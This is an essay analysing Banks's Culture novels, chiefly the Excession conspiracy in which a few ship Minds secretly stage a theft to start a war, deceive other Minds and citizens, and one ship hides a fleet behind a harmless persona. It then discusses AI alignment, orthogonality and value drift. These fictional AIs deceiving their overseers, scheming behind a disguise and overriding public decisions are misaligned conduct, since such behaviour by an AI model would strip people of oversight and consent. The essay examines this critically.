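In *Excession*, a few Minds try to start a war that nobody in the Culture has voted for. Their target is the Affront, a jovial and extremely cruel species with a growing empire. They trick a group of Affronters into stealing a fleet of Culture warships, to give the Culture a respectable reason to fight. Banks tells the story out of order and partly through coded messages between ships, so readers can easily finish the book unsure who did what.

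### The neighbours

The Culture knew about the Affront for centuries before the Idiran War and asked a gentler species, the Padressahl, to guide them. The Culture Wiki recounts that Affronters ate a Padressahl trade delegation during this period, and that the Padressahl gave them their name as a rebuke. The Affronters liked the name and kept it. About a century after the war, the Padressahl Sublimed and left the Culture to deal with the Affront. The Culture was at the height of its military power but did not want another great war. It bribed the Affront, let them steal technology and gave them the means to build Orbitals, hoping to slow their conquests.

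These measures did little for the Affront's victims. The Affronters are skilled geneticists who have bred game animals to feel extra terror at the outline of an Affronter. They have also altered their own females so that sex hurts. Yet Byr Genar-Hofoen, the Culture's human representative among them, thoroughly enjoys their parties, and TV Tropes' *Excession* notes that other species also find them likeable and funny.

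### A committee by invitation

The Excession is a black sphere that appears in space and does things the Culture had thought impossible. A Culture ship, the *Problem Child*, had met a similar object more than two thousand years earlier, but it disappeared before anyone could study it properly. The *Fate Amenable to Change* reports the new one. SelfAwarePatterns (2026) calls the encounter a reversal of roles, because the Culture is usually the most advanced society in the story but here is far behind whoever made the sphere.

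A group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge. The Culture Wiki's *Mind Incident Group* describes how such committees form. A Mind that notices a possible crisis starts talking, usually in secret, to a few others that think as it does. They bring in more Minds as the crisis grows, and one eventually becomes the coordinator. The Gang's first coordinator, the *Wisdom Like Silence*, got the job at random. The others threw it out for being boring, and the *Not Invented Here* took over. The Gang also invited several legendary old ships that many Minds had thought lost.

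This is a reasonable way to collect experience quickly, but it also lets a faction fill a committee with its friends. The random choice of coordinator was the one step that no faction could control, and the Gang discarded the result in favor of the *Not Invented Here*. According to The Culture Wiki's *Kiss My Ass*, a list of ships in the novels, one passage in *Excession* has that ship believed destroyed five centuries earlier, while another gives it an ordinary, well-documented past. Banks may have made a mistake, or the ship may be using a false past to hide something.

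### The warships at Pittance

Some of the Gang's members wanted to force a war on the Affront, who do not seem to have been planning one. The plotters offered a group of Affronters the chance to steal warships from Pittance, where the Culture had stored part of its fleet since the Idiran War.

The *Attitude Adjuster*, a warship that was officially disarmed but still had all its weapons, went to Pittance with the Affronters. The ships there trusted it because it belonged to the Culture. The raiders killed Gestra Ishmethit, a shy man and the only human living there. The *Attitude Adjuster* woke the stored ships, tricked their Minds into following it and set off with them towards the Excession.

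The Excession made the theft worth the risk, since whoever controlled the Excession might learn to do things that the Culture couldn't. An ambitious Affronter could therefore believe that his side had a chance. The plotters expected the Culture to win quickly, after which it could end the torture.

The main ships knew very different amounts about the conspiracy. Readers have to piece together who was in it, and the roles of the first two ships in the table are less certain than that of the *Attitude Adjuster*.

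| Ship | Part in the story | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| *Not Invented Here* | Coordinated the Gang and apparently led the plot | The plan for war |
| *Steely Glint* | Parent ship of the *Attitude Adjuster*, and apparently a plotter | The plan for war |
| *Attitude Adjuster* | Betrayed Pittance | The plan, and who else was in it |
| The stored warships | Joined the stolen fleet | Only what the *Attitude Adjuster* told them |
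| *Shoot Them Later* | Joined the Gang but distrusted it | Suspected a conspiracy |
| *Serious Callers Only* | Compared suspicions with the *Shoot Them Later* | Suspected a conspiracy |
| *Anticipation Of A New Lover's Arrival, The* | Objected to the schemes around the Excession | Came to see that some Minds wanted war |
| *Killing Time* | Discovered the theft | Nothing until the defences at Pittance opened fire |
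| *Sleeper Service* | Answered the Gang's call for help | Had a secret fleet of its own |

### Reading the headers

Readers learn much of this from the ships' messages, which Dragonmount describes as something between a telegram and an email. A header above each message gives the kind of transmission, the level of encryption and the time. Below these, an "x" marks the sender and an "o" marks the addressee. Fans have used the format in their own stories, such as *Exit Interview* (2018) on AO3.

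The times in the message headers help readers put scattered events in order, and the names show which ships are keeping secrets from which. For example, the *Shoot Them Later*, a committee member, writes privately to the *Serious Callers Only* about whether the committee can be trusted. The header shows that the other members were not supposed to see these doubts, which might not be clear from the text alone. The best way to follow the plot is to compare what a ship tells the whole committee with what it tells a friend on the same day.

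The headers don't show whether a ship is telling the truth. A plotter can lie as easily in a private message as in a public one, and two honest ships that share a suspicion look much like two conspirators.

### The Killing Time's revenge

The suspicious ships had no proof until the *Killing Time*, a warship with strict ideas about military discipline, went to check on Pittance. According to the Culture Wiki's article on the ship, the defences destroyed a small craft it had sent ahead. The *Killing Time* realised that an enemy had taken the store and left at once to warn the others. It then asked permission to go after the *Attitude Adjuster*. It didn't expect to survive, so it asked several ships to look after a copy of its mind.

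The *Attitude Adjuster* had told the other ships in the stolen fleet to imitate it, which briefly fooled the *Killing Time* when it arrived. The *Killing Time* then identified the *Attitude Adjuster* and used its effector, the same device that the *Grey Area* uses on human brains, to interrogate it and demand the names of the other plotters. It also recovered a copy of Gestra Ishmethit's mind, but failed to make the *Attitude Adjuster* call off the attack. Finally it made the traitor face its responsibility for what might be billions of deaths, and the *Attitude Adjuster* killed itself by turning its engine fields on its own Mind.

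The Culture Wiki attributes this death to overwhelming guilt. According to TV Tropes, the *Killing Time* took control of the other ship's mind and made it conclude that it deserved to die. Remorse would show that the ship had a conscience, and conscience may restrain another Mind earlier next time. If the *Killing Time* instead caused the despair with its effector, it executed the other ship without a trial.

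Its next act is harder to excuse. Before it went back to help defend the Excession, it destroyed three more ships from Pittance, though their Minds had done nothing worse than believe another Culture ship.

### How the war ended

The *Sleeper Service* did more than any other ship to prevent a long war. It was still working for Special Circumstances while posing as a harmless Eccentric that stored sleeping people and arranged them in scenes from history. It converted its spare mass into engine and raced towards the Excession at 233,000 times the speed of light, or about 640 light years a day. It had also secretly built more than 80,000 warships, a fleet the Affront could not match, and released them when it arrived.

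The Excession reacted to this show of force by sending a wave of destructive energy towards the *Sleeper Service*. In desperation, the ship transmitted a complete copy of its mind into the object. The wave stopped, the Excession vanished and the brief war ended. In an epilogue, the Excession explains that it had been judging whether the civilisations it met were ready for contact with its makers, and had decided that they weren't. The plot had thus helped to spoil what may have been the Culture's best chance to learn about other universes.

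The fate of the surviving plotters is much less clear than that of the *Attitude Adjuster*. TV Tropes says only that they were "apparently punished". The Culture could treat them as defective AIs, but someone has to decide that a Mind is defective, and the plotters were among the Minds that others trusted to make such decisions. TV Tropes says that the Affront went on as before, while The Culture Wiki says that the Culture began to limit their expansion more directly, which would mean the plotters got a little of what they wanted.

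### What people were told

The causes of a war are easier to hide than the war itself, and Banks says little about what the Culture's public learned about either. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes the biological population as "blissfully ignorant" of the issues that occupy the machines.

Even humans in the middle of the crisis hear false stories. Special Circumstances tells Genar-Hofoen that he must board the *Sleeper Service* to steal the stored mind of Zreyn Tramow, once the nominal captain of the *Problem Child*. In fact, the *Sleeper Service* will help only if he visits. Forty years earlier, he and Dajeil Gelian were each pregnant with the other's child. After he was unfaithful, she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She has lived on the ship ever since, with her own pregnancy suspended. The ship feels partly responsible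 and wants them to make peace.

The Gang had a fair reason for secrecy at first, because announcing where the Excession was could have sent every ambitious power nearby racing to claim it. That doesn't justify hiding a plan to start a war, and neither does the speed at which Minds think. In a passage that Fetlińska cites, a drone checks all its systems, surveys its surroundings and thinks over its situation in 1,853 milliseconds. No human could take part in decisions made that quickly, but the ships needed weeks to reach the Excession, which left plenty of time for a ballot on what the Culture should do about the Affront.

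### The case for a short war

The plotters' best argument is that the Culture's peace with the Affront did not protect the Affront's victims, who were suffering every day. Centuries of bribery and patient example had not ended their suffering. The Culture was so much stronger that a war should have been short. Afterwards, the Culture could have freed the animals and subject peoples and restored the females' bodies.

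In a passage that TV Tropes reprints, the *Attitude Adjuster* rejects the common view of the Affront as merry rascals with some bad habits. "Their cruelty was the point," it thinks, and their good humour was partly an accident and partly a trick. The ship needs to justify a betrayal, but what Banks shows of the Affront mostly supports its opinion. For example, they deliberately redesigned an animal to make it more afraid.

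The plotters needed a trick because the Culture would have looked like a bully if it had attacked the Affront, a neighbour that wanted good relations. An attack by the Affront would solve this problem and persuade Culture citizens, who might have voted against a war of choice after the last one.

The argument depends on the war being short. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the Affront torture a million beings to death each year. After a century, a war that killed 100 million people and stopped this would have saved more lives than it took. But if there were also a one in twenty chance that the war would spread and kill ten billion, the expected number of deaths would be 595 million, and it would take almost six centuries to save that many lives. The Culture might have reformed the Affront peacefully by then. The plotters also used an object that nobody understood as bait, and it endangered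 the ships around it more than the Affront did.

### The objections

The ship *Anticipation Of A New Lover's Arrival, The* attacked the plotters' motives. According to TV Tropes, it complained that Minds which looked down on humans had started scheming for possession of the Excession the moment it appeared, like "the kings of old, fighting over gold and rubies". The comparison fits much of what the Minds do, but it may be unfair to the plotters, who used the Excession to start a war because they wanted to end torture.

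The *Killing Time* complained instead that one of its own side had betrayed it. A warship can do its job only if it can trust what other Culture ships tell it. The *Attitude Adjuster* used that trust to turn sleeping ships into weapons for the Affront, without giving them a chance to refuse.

There is also something wrong with punishing the Affront for a theft that the Culture's own Minds had arranged. Courts in many countries will throw out a case if the police talked the accused into the crime. The plotters could argue that the Affront deserved to be stopped for what they did at home, whoever suggested the raid on Pittance. But the theft was no evidence for that, and its only purpose would then have been to mislead everyone who had to judge the war, including the Culture's citizens.

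If the truth had come out after a victory, it would also have harmed Contact's work elsewhere. Other civilisations would have had good reason to wonder whether the next attack on the Culture was real, and a young society that Contact was trying to help could fairly have asked what it was being tempted to do.

None of these objections rules out lying to foreigners, which Special Circumstances does regularly, as it did to Emperor Nicosar. TV Tropes cites a line in *Excession* that mentions a steering committee's report on "allowed subterfuges" after the "debacle" in Azad. The Minds seem to have had second thoughts and written some rules about deception as a result. The plotters went further than the drone that deceived Nicosar, because they also deceived other Minds.

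### Who stopped whom

A sceptical reader could conclude that the Culture's democracy is for show. The citizens voted on the Idiran War, but in *Excession* a few Minds nearly start another war on their behalf. Damnjanović describes the Culture as deciding everything by referendum but concedes in a footnote that *Excession* somewhat undermines this idea. Kirkus Reviews wrote in 1996 that Minds "subtly controlled" the Culture. An archived overview of the series, *The Culture*, says more gently that the Minds usually form a consensus on major decisions and the citizens join in "if appropriate", though in *Excession* the Minds also decide when the citizens' involvement is appropriate.

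If the plotters could simply have ordered a war, they wouldn't have needed to fake an attack or hide their plans from their colleagues. They staged the theft because they thought other Minds and the public would refuse to fight without a good reason, so public opinion still had some power.

Elected governments have done similar things. In October 1956, Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that Israel would attack Egypt and that they would then send troops on the pretext of separating the two sides. The British government didn't tell Parliament, and the prime minister, Anthony Eden, later denied to the House of Commons that he had known of the attack in advance. This was a disgrace, but it doesn't show that British elections were meaningless. Eden soon resigned, and voters could have removed his party at the next election, though they chose not to. Citizens of the Culture have no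 election in which they could remove the *Not Invented Here*.

A more hopeful reading is that power in the Culture is too widely spread for a conspiracy to succeed. Any ship can ask questions, refuse to help or tell others what it has found. The *Shoot Them Later* and *Serious Callers Only* didn't need permission to pursue their suspicions, and the plotters couldn't dismiss the *Killing Time* before it reported what it had seen.

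But the Minds' checks on one another work less well than this suggests. According to a passage from *The Player of Games* that Norman quotes, the privacy that protects human thoughts also covers anything held in a Mind. Nobody can audit a Mind, so a plot can stay secret until somebody acts on it. By the time the *Killing Time* had proof of the conspiracy, Gestra Ishmethit was dead and the Affront had the fleet.

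Respect for other Minds' judgement can even make things worse. When the *Fate Amenable to Change* obeys the advice to keep away from the Excession, the narration calls this "collective responsibility", then explains that this means "sharing the blame". Such pressure can restrain a reckless ship, but it doesn't help when the ships giving the advice include the plotters, because an honest ship that defers to the committee is then deferring to them. In *Surface Detail*, a ship's avatar jokes that it would refuse to arm Lededje unless it received a request from a "properly constituted committee of my strategically informed intellectual superiors", the kind of group that included the plotters in *Excession*.

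A faction might find it much harder to take over a committee whose members already distrust each other. According to The Culture Wiki, the committee that handles the crisis in *Surface Detail* has members from different branches of Contact who bicker openly and coordinate badly, which is a drawback in an emergency.

The *Sleeper Service* is also a problem for the view that the system worked. The plotters' secret preparations for war failed largely because this one ship had made its own, building an enormous fleet without telling the public, and because the Excession happened to stop its attack and leave. The *Sleeper Service* wanted to stop the fighting, but if it had joined the plotters, it is hard to say who could have stopped them.

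Humans matter very little on either reading. If a few Minds nearly started a war, they mostly had to fool other Minds, and if independent Minds stopped them, citizens played no part. Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie, who says that the main plot of *Excession* "is played out over their heads". She also cites a passage in the novel that compares human scheming with that of Minds. Human plots lead to practical jokes and love affairs that go wrong, whereas Minds conceal whole civilisations from one another or try to change the course of a society's history.

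Genar-Hofoen comes closest to being an exception, because the *Sleeper Service* demands him in return for its help, but the ships make that bargain among themselves. Ulver Seich, whom Special Circumstances recruits to intercept him, has almost no effect on the outcome. At the end of the novel, the Culture rewards Genar-Hofoen with the body of an Affronter, and he goes back to live among the people the plotters had thought it worth going to war to stop.

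## Why the Minds are good

The plotters in *Excession* wanted to stop torture, and they showed no wish to enslave the humans of their own civilisation. Minds in the stories hardly ever show such a wish, although humans could not stop them from acting on it. Banks offers several partial explanations for this across his essay, his novels and an interview, and some of them conflict.

### What the designers ask for

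In the essay, Banks writes that other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for virtually all of its history, within "very broad parameters". The AIs are designed to want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and to find existence and their own thoughts rewarding.

The list doesn't include kindness, and a Mind could have all these traits without caring about people. Enjoying existence removes one motive for harm, since a contented Mind has little reason to resent running an Orbital's drains. But it could still clear the people off the Orbital if it wanted more room for its experiments.

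Banks may have thought helpfulness too obvious to mention. Earlier in the essay he admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but adds that the design of their software "may be amenable to optimization in this regard". He thinks it quite possible that the AIs would then agree to help their civilisation, though he doesn't explain what the designers would have to do.

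In 2010 Banks told Roberts that to become like the Culture we would have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", which he called "another big ask". Letting AIs be themselves is hard to combine with optimising their software. An AI designed to be fond of people may be free to follow its own wishes, but its designers chose those wishes. Parents also shape what their children want, though much less precisely.

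### Where is the fun in that?

Banks argues that domination would bore an intelligent machine. He imagines a Von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself that build further copies, until the universe contains nothing else. An AI could make one, he says, but "where is the fun in that?" He thinks interest comes from the unknown, so a universe without surprises would be "anathema to any self-respecting AI". He suspects that only humans fear such machines, because we half understand the obsession behind them.

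This is a fairly good argument against conquest for its own sake, since a galaxy full of people doing odd things is more interesting than one full of copies. But an AI might expand for another reason. If it wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, it would have a reason to copy itself even if it didn't enjoy doing so, because each copy could help with the calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that more resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it might take them from us without any interest in ruling us.

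Curiosity can also lead to cruelty. A Mind might want to know how a city behaves when the food runs out, and the most direct way to learn would be to cut off the food. Curiosity could also make a Mind neglect people altogether. In *Excession*, Minds explore imaginary universes in what they call Infinite Fun Space, and some enjoy this so much that they stop caring about the real one. A Hub has to find fifty billion people more interesting than Infinite Fun Space, or have some other reason to look after them.

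Banks accepts that a Von Neumann machine occasionally gets loose, probably by accident. He expects it not to last long against beings with "a more rounded wit", who will want to alter its software a little and make friends. That may be reassuring in a galaxy that already has a Culture, but the first civilisation to have such an accident would have no friendly Minds to help it.

### Machines that go wrong

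Banks writes that the way the Culture creates AIs produces a few defective ones, which can choose redesign, a more limited role or exile. In *The Player of Games*, Mawhrin-Skel claims to be one of these, saying that Special Circumstances took away its weapons because its character turned out to be unsuitable.

The broad parameters help explain why some AIs turn out badly. Designers who leave most of a personality open will get more variety, including some they didn't want. The Culture apparently accepts this and deals with the failures afterwards.

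A Mind with bad values would be hard to detect. Minds don't inspect one another's thoughts, so they have to judge by behaviour, and a hostile Mind could behave perfectly until it had a chance of winning. Boris the Brave suggests that Minds with bad values stay in line or leave because they can predict that they would lose a fight. If so, some of the good conduct in the novels is only prudence. The *Sleeper Service*, which meant well, posed as a harmless Eccentric for decades while building a fleet, and the same disguise would have worked for a hostile Mind.

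### AIs without a culture

Readers also attribute to *Look to Windward* the idea that an AI built without any cultural bias Sublimes at once. The claim is usually paraphrased, so its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. If it is right, the Minds stay in the material universe only because their makers gave them attachments to it. Every powerful AI still around would have some character, because those without one would have left.

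Bias would explain why an AI stays, but it would make the AI kind only if it were the right bias. The Minds' goodness would therefore depend on their upbringing. The Culture would have good Minds because a fairly decent society made the early ones, while an empire like Azad could make its machines loyal to the emperor.

The idea that an AI with no cultural bias would Sublime immediately also fits badly with any claim that intelligence alone makes a machine good, because Banks considered Subliming selfish.

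### The Argument of Increasing Decency

*The Hydrogen Sonata* contains the passage that comes closest to making intelligence the source of goodness. The political scientist Dan Nexon quotes it at length in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) and explains that it comes from a discussion of whether the whole universe is a simulation. If it is, the simulators are clever enough to fool Culture Minds, and Banks considers what they might be like.

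According to the "Argument of Increasing Decency", cruelty is linked to stupidity, while intelligence, imagination, empathy and good behaviour go together. Anyone clever enough to fool a Mind with a simulation must therefore be extremely decent, "much like Culture Minds, then, except more so". The narrator immediately doubts this, because the pattern "might also be the result of a trick": the simulators could have arranged for intelligence and kindness to go together in this universe.

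The passage uses the Minds' goodness as part of the evidence for a conclusion about somebody else, so it doesn't explain why they are good. It does show that the idea existed in Banks's universe and that he knew of at least one objection to it.

The idea has some merit. People do a lot of harm because they misunderstand others or can't imagine their pain. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), published a year before the novel, that violence had declined over the centuries and that better reasoning was one of the causes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, reports that some people extend this pattern to superintelligent machines and expect them to be benevolent too.

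But someone can understand pain without caring about it. A torturer needs to know what hurts, and the Affronters had to understand their prey's fear quite well to breed animals that felt more of it. Reasoning may have made humans kinder mainly because nearly all of us start with some sympathy for others, which reasoning can extend to strangers, but an AI might start with none.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this objection. As *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) puts it, any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Bostrom himself says "more or less" any, since a very simple mind may not be able to hold a complicated goal. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

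*AI Risk Skepticism* says that the thesis directly demonstrates that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. That claim is too strong, because the thesis is disputed. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will want to act on it. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent mind couldn't remain cruel. But these philosophers would have to explain why the chess program is a bad guide to such minds. They might say that it doesn't understand anything.

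Even if Bostrom's thesis is right, it is about which minds are possible, while the novel's argument is about which are common. Intelligent species that live in groups have to cooperate, and they may pass some of their kindness on to the machines they build. Intelligence and decency could then go together in most cases without one causing the other. But a tendency is not enough for the Culture, because it has millions of ships. If one Mind in a million were brilliant and cruel, several such Minds could be carrying passengers.

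Boris the Brave rejects the view that the Minds are too clever to be bad. He says the novels contain plenty of other superintelligences with different values, but he doesn't name any in his post. One clear example would show that superintelligences aren't necessarily good, though they could still tend to be.

### The Hub's guilt

The Hub of Masaq' is better evidence that Minds have a conscience than any general argument. It was the Mind of a ship called the *Lasting Damage* in the Idiran War, and eight hundred years later it still can't forgive itself for the residents who died on the Orbitals it destroyed. When Quilan comes to kill it, the Hub discovers the plot in time to save the Orbital. It tells him about its own experience of war, and the two of them choose to die together on the night of the concert.

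In The New Atlantis, Jacobs writes that no Mind in the novels ever harms a person, and calls the Hub's suicide "one strange case" of a Mind destroying itself. Jacobs overlooks the residents of the Orbitals the Hub destroyed in the war, whose deaths help explain the suicide. The Hub judges itself by a standard it failed to meet, which is roughly what having a conscience means. It doesn't excuse itself by saying that the war was just or that it gave people time to leave.

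The Hub's guilt didn't save anyone on the Orbitals it destroyed, though. At the time, it believed that keeping the Orbitals from the Idirans mattered more than their lives. Conscience may have made it more careful afterwards, but a conscientious Mind can still kill people if it thinks the cause is good enough.

The Hub's death also raises a problem for the idea that Minds are good because they were designed to be. The Culture designs AIs to want to live and to enjoy existence, yet the Hub gives up a long and interesting life. If eight centuries of memory can outweigh a desire that the designers built in, other experiences could presumably outweigh a built-in affection for humans.

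### The Chelgrian civil war

Quilan's people, the Chelgrians, have a good reason to hate the Culture. They are descended from predators and had a very rigid caste system. According to Jacobs, Contact decided this system was holding them back and secretly encouraged a movement for equality. This caused a civil war that killed billions. The Culture then admitted it had been behind the movement.

The admission counts in the Minds' favour, because governments seldom volunteer such information. The war shows that good intentions and enormous intelligence don't guarantee good results. Jacobs notes that the novel doesn't explain why the Minds failed to foresee it. He infers that they can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at predicting everyone else.

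*The Hydrogen Sonata*, which came out twelve years later, suggests another possible reason. A Mind could forecast what a society will do by simulating it, but the most accurate simulation would contain conscious people. Switching it off afterwards would kill them all, and the passage Nexon quotes calls this genocide. Decent Minds therefore have to avoid the most accurate forecasts. Their reluctance to simulate people is one of the clearer signs that they respect people who have no power over them, though Boris the Brave lists it among their "weird inconsistencies". Not all Minds show this restraint. Nexon mentions that one called the *Caconym* shuts down a simulation that it had earlier used to argue that even the least important simulated life matters.

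### The defence from statistics

Because it can't forecast perfectly, the Culture relies on statistics about what happened when it intervened and when it didn't. Roberts asked Banks whether the Chelgrian war showed that this approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks said it proved only that "you'll never get it right every time", even with good statistics and the best intentions. He said the Culture would add the lesson to its statistics and be more cautious in later interventions. He hoped readers could see how horrified and guilty the Culture felt, and that the disaster was nearly unique.

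The size of a policy's failures matters as well as their number. A policy can be right even if it sometimes fails, and a surgeon who loses one patient in a hundred may still be right to operate. But suppose Contact intervenes in a hundred societies. In ninety-nine of them it prevents 40 million deaths each, or 3.96 billion altogether, and in the hundredth it starts a civil war that kills five billion. Contact would have caused about a billion more deaths than it prevented, despite succeeding 99 times out of 100.

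Very rare disasters are also hard to learn from. After a hundred interventions without a disaster, the risk of each one could still be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate a run of a hundred without a disaster would happen about one time in twenty. If the Chelgrian war really was nearly unique, the Culture has few cases to compare it with. Being more cautious could also mean leaving alone some societies that the Culture would have helped.

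Shmilev's *From a Galactic War to a Hydrogen Sonata* examines how these calculations fit utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's well-being. A utilitarian would accept the method and ask only whether the sums were right. A Chelgrian could object that her family had never agreed to bear the risk, even if the average result was good. The Minds of Contact also choose the interventions and judge the results themselves. They may be honest, but their figures would be easier to trust if someone else checked them.

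Diziet Sma admits more doubt than the defence from statistics requires. In a passage from *Use of Weapons* that Jacobs quotes, she tells Zakalwe that Special Circumstances thinks it can prove it is right, "but we can never be sure". When he says that this might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour, she agrees that it might be one.

Statistics can't justify the end of *Look to Windward*. The Culture sends a partly conscious "terror weapon" after one of its Chelgrian enemies, and it kills him in a deliberately horrible way. Jacobs points out that nobody else is there to be frightened, so the cruelty doesn't seem to deter anyone. Perhaps the Culture let other plotters learn how he died. If it didn't, the killing looks like revenge, which the Culture ordered or allowed just after losing a Mind to guilt about killing.

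### The first Minds and their successors

All these explanations apply to a Culture that already has good Minds. Good existing AIs can design a new Mind well and correct it if it goes wrong. But humans must have built the first powerful AIs, and Banks says very little about how they made them safe.

He says in the essay that the Culture's ancestors reached this stage around the time they began to live in space. Humans and AIs cooperated at first to survive there, and only later turned to moral aims. Shared danger could well explain the early friendship, since an AI on a fragile habitat might need humans to repair it. But once machines could do all the repairs, the AIs no longer needed people and could have left or taken over. Perhaps they had grown attached to people by then, and gave the same attachment to the AIs they built.

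The Minds would still have had to pass on their concern for people for about nine thousand years. Suppose each line of Minds designed its successors every hundred years, with a 1 per cent chance each time of losing that concern. After ninety generations, only about 40 per cent of the lines would still have it. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent would.

Correction could work much better than careful copying alone. Suppose the chance of failure is again 1 per cent, but in each generation the other Minds find and redesign half of the bad ones. The share of bad Minds then settles at just under 1 per cent. Banks probably had something close to this in mind when he described redesign and exile.

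Minds can correct one another only if faults appear in a few of them at a time. If every generation cared slightly less about humans than the last, no Mind would look odd beside its contemporaries, so none would see anything to correct. Banks writes that relations between people and machines in the Culture have gone through long fashions, including periods when humans merged much more closely with machines, but he doesn't explain what prevents a fashion for neglecting humans.

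Bostrom's work gives one reason to expect the Minds' values to stay stable. An AI that wants people to flourish will usually want to go on wanting it, because people would be worse off if it stopped. This matters in the Culture because, according to *Matter*, each Mind writes its own operating system. A kind Mind would be careful to preserve its kindness when doing so. By the same reasoning, a cruel Mind would want to stay cruel, which makes the first generation even more important.

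### What readers interested in AI have said

Much of this discussion uses the term "alignment", which means making an AI's goals match those of the people it affects. In his 2025 post, which also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI safety write, Boris the Brave concluded that the Minds "have not solved alignment", because some go rogue and the other Minds can't or won't inspect them beforehand. He argued that the Culture must have locked in the values of its founding Minds, which keep their position through strength and monitoring.

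One reader replied that the Minds may have solved the problem for machines less clever than themselves, such as drones, but not for other Minds. This fits the novels rather well. Another thought that a society needs some fixed values to stop a group of fanatics from using its factories to exterminate everyone else. That is a fair argument for a few basic prohibitions, but not for fixing the founders' opinions on everything. The Minds also seem too quarrelsome for their values to be completely locked in. They split over the Idiran War, and Banks says they changed how they intervened after the Chelgrian war.

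The heads of AI companies have mostly praised the result, in remarks from 2018 to 2024 that Boucher and McAvan collected in their 2026 article. Hassabis called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI has matched human abilities in general. In 2020 he said that it showed how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. This describes the outcome but leaves out the difficult part of reaching it. Boucher and McAvan also quote the journalist Timothy Cross, who in 2017 called the books "a reassuring tonic" for worried technology leaders because the Culture has gained the promised benefits of AI and avoided its pitfalls.

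Amodei's 2024 essay comes closer to an explanation. In *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, daHIFI quotes him as crediting the Culture's success to "basic human intuitions of fairness, cooperation, curiosity, and autonomy". Even if he is right about humans, an AI would have to acquire these intuitions before it could act on them.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* points out that an AI could cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. A neutral AI that wanted the Earth's iron, for example, could still be dangerous to us. This is a reason to reject an argument that *AI Risk Skepticism* attributes to some people who aren't worried about AI. They argue that only a small share of possible AIs would be actively malicious, so we may get a neutral or friendly one by chance.

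Luck may be the best explanation within the stories, however. Banks's galaxy has held a great many civilisations, and those whose machines destroyed them would not have grown into a Culture. Readers see one of the survivors, and its survival doesn't show how another civilisation could build safe machines.

### Why Banks left it out

At the end of the essay, Banks says the Culture's formation was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than its later manner might suggest, but that the story is too complicated to tell there. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* regrets that much of this history will now remain untold. When Roberts asked Banks in 2010 how much of it he had worked out, he replied, "I've never worked it out." He had left it open in case he wanted to set a story in that period, but suspected that only the mature Culture really interested him.

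He wasn't very interested in debates about AI either. He told Roberts that they reminded him of experts who claimed to have proved that no rocket could carry its own weight into orbit, because they hadn't thought of building it in stages. He considered AI inevitable barring a catastrophe, and thought arguments about its character were premature, though probably still worth having. The comparison supports his belief that AI is possible, but not his view that arguments about its character are premature, since engineers had to learn to steer rockets before they put anyone on board.

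Banks had read less comfortable predictions in *Mind Children* (1988), in which the robotics researcher Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to succeed humans as their descendants. The book impressed him, but he couldn't recall it changing his mind about anything.

The simplest reason for the gap is that Banks needed good Minds for his stories. Zakalwe's employers had to be the good guys, and a long account of how their machines became trustworthy wouldn't have helped Banks tell his story. He treats faster-than-light travel in much the same way, with an explanation he cheerfully calls fake, though he thought AI, unlike faster-than-light travel, would probably happen.

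Banks may also have made the Minds good out of hope. Norman calls the Culture Banks's "personal utopia". Banks told Roberts that humanity might stumble into utopia partly by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are", which could at least give us some perspective on ourselves. He didn't claim that they would be more decent because they were smarter. But he thought humans were too violent and xenophobic to build a good society, so he had an obvious reason to hope that machines would turn out better.

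Jacobs raises another possibility, that Banks occasionally plants "a seed of doubt" about the Minds on purpose. The terror weapon, the doubts about increasing decency and the plot against the Affront support this reading, because they make it harder to believe that the Minds are always good. But they don't explain why Banks says so little about the first Minds. He had never worked out an answer, so he can hardly have been hiding one.

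## Anarchist society or benevolent dictatorship

In an anarchist society nobody rules anybody else, whereas a benevolent dictator rules people for their own good without asking them. Readers have described the Culture both ways, though they mostly agree about what happens in the novels. They differ partly because the episodes vary so much in who made the decision, who could refuse, who could find out what was going on and who could undo it.

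| Episode | Who decided | Who could refuse | Who could find out | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable cars on Masaq' | Residents, by vote, once the Hub had offered factory time | The Hub | Everyone on the Orbital | Residents, by another vote |
| Leaving Earth alone in 1977 | The ship *Arbitrary* | Nobody on Earth | The crew | Contact, at any time |
| Linter's choice to stay on Earth | Linter | The ship | His crewmates | Linter, until the ship left |
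| Gurgeh's journey to Azad | Special Circumstances | Gurgeh, if he accepted disgrace | Gurgeh, but only in part | Nobody |
| Lededje's slap-drone | One ship's Mind | Not Lededje | Lededje | Another Mind, by giving her a lift |
| The Idiran War | All citizens, by vote | Any ship or habitat, by leaving | Everyone | Voters, except for the deaths |
| The raid on Pittance | A few Minds | Not the ships they tricked | Other Minds, too late | Nobody, though the *Sleeper Service* helped to end the war |

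Citizens have the most say over things that nobody could hide from them, such as pylons on the next hill or a war across the galaxy, and the least over Contact's work. But Contact is small, and someone who lived on an Orbital for four centuries without meeting a Contact ship might reasonably think she lived in a democracy rather preoccupied with small matters.

### Humans, drones and ships

A human in the Culture decides almost everything about her own life and has one vote on matters that also affect other people. She can refuse nearly anything except a slap-drone. But she learns about public affairs largely through machines, and to undo something a Mind has done, she has to find out about it and then persuade other voters or find another Mind to help her.

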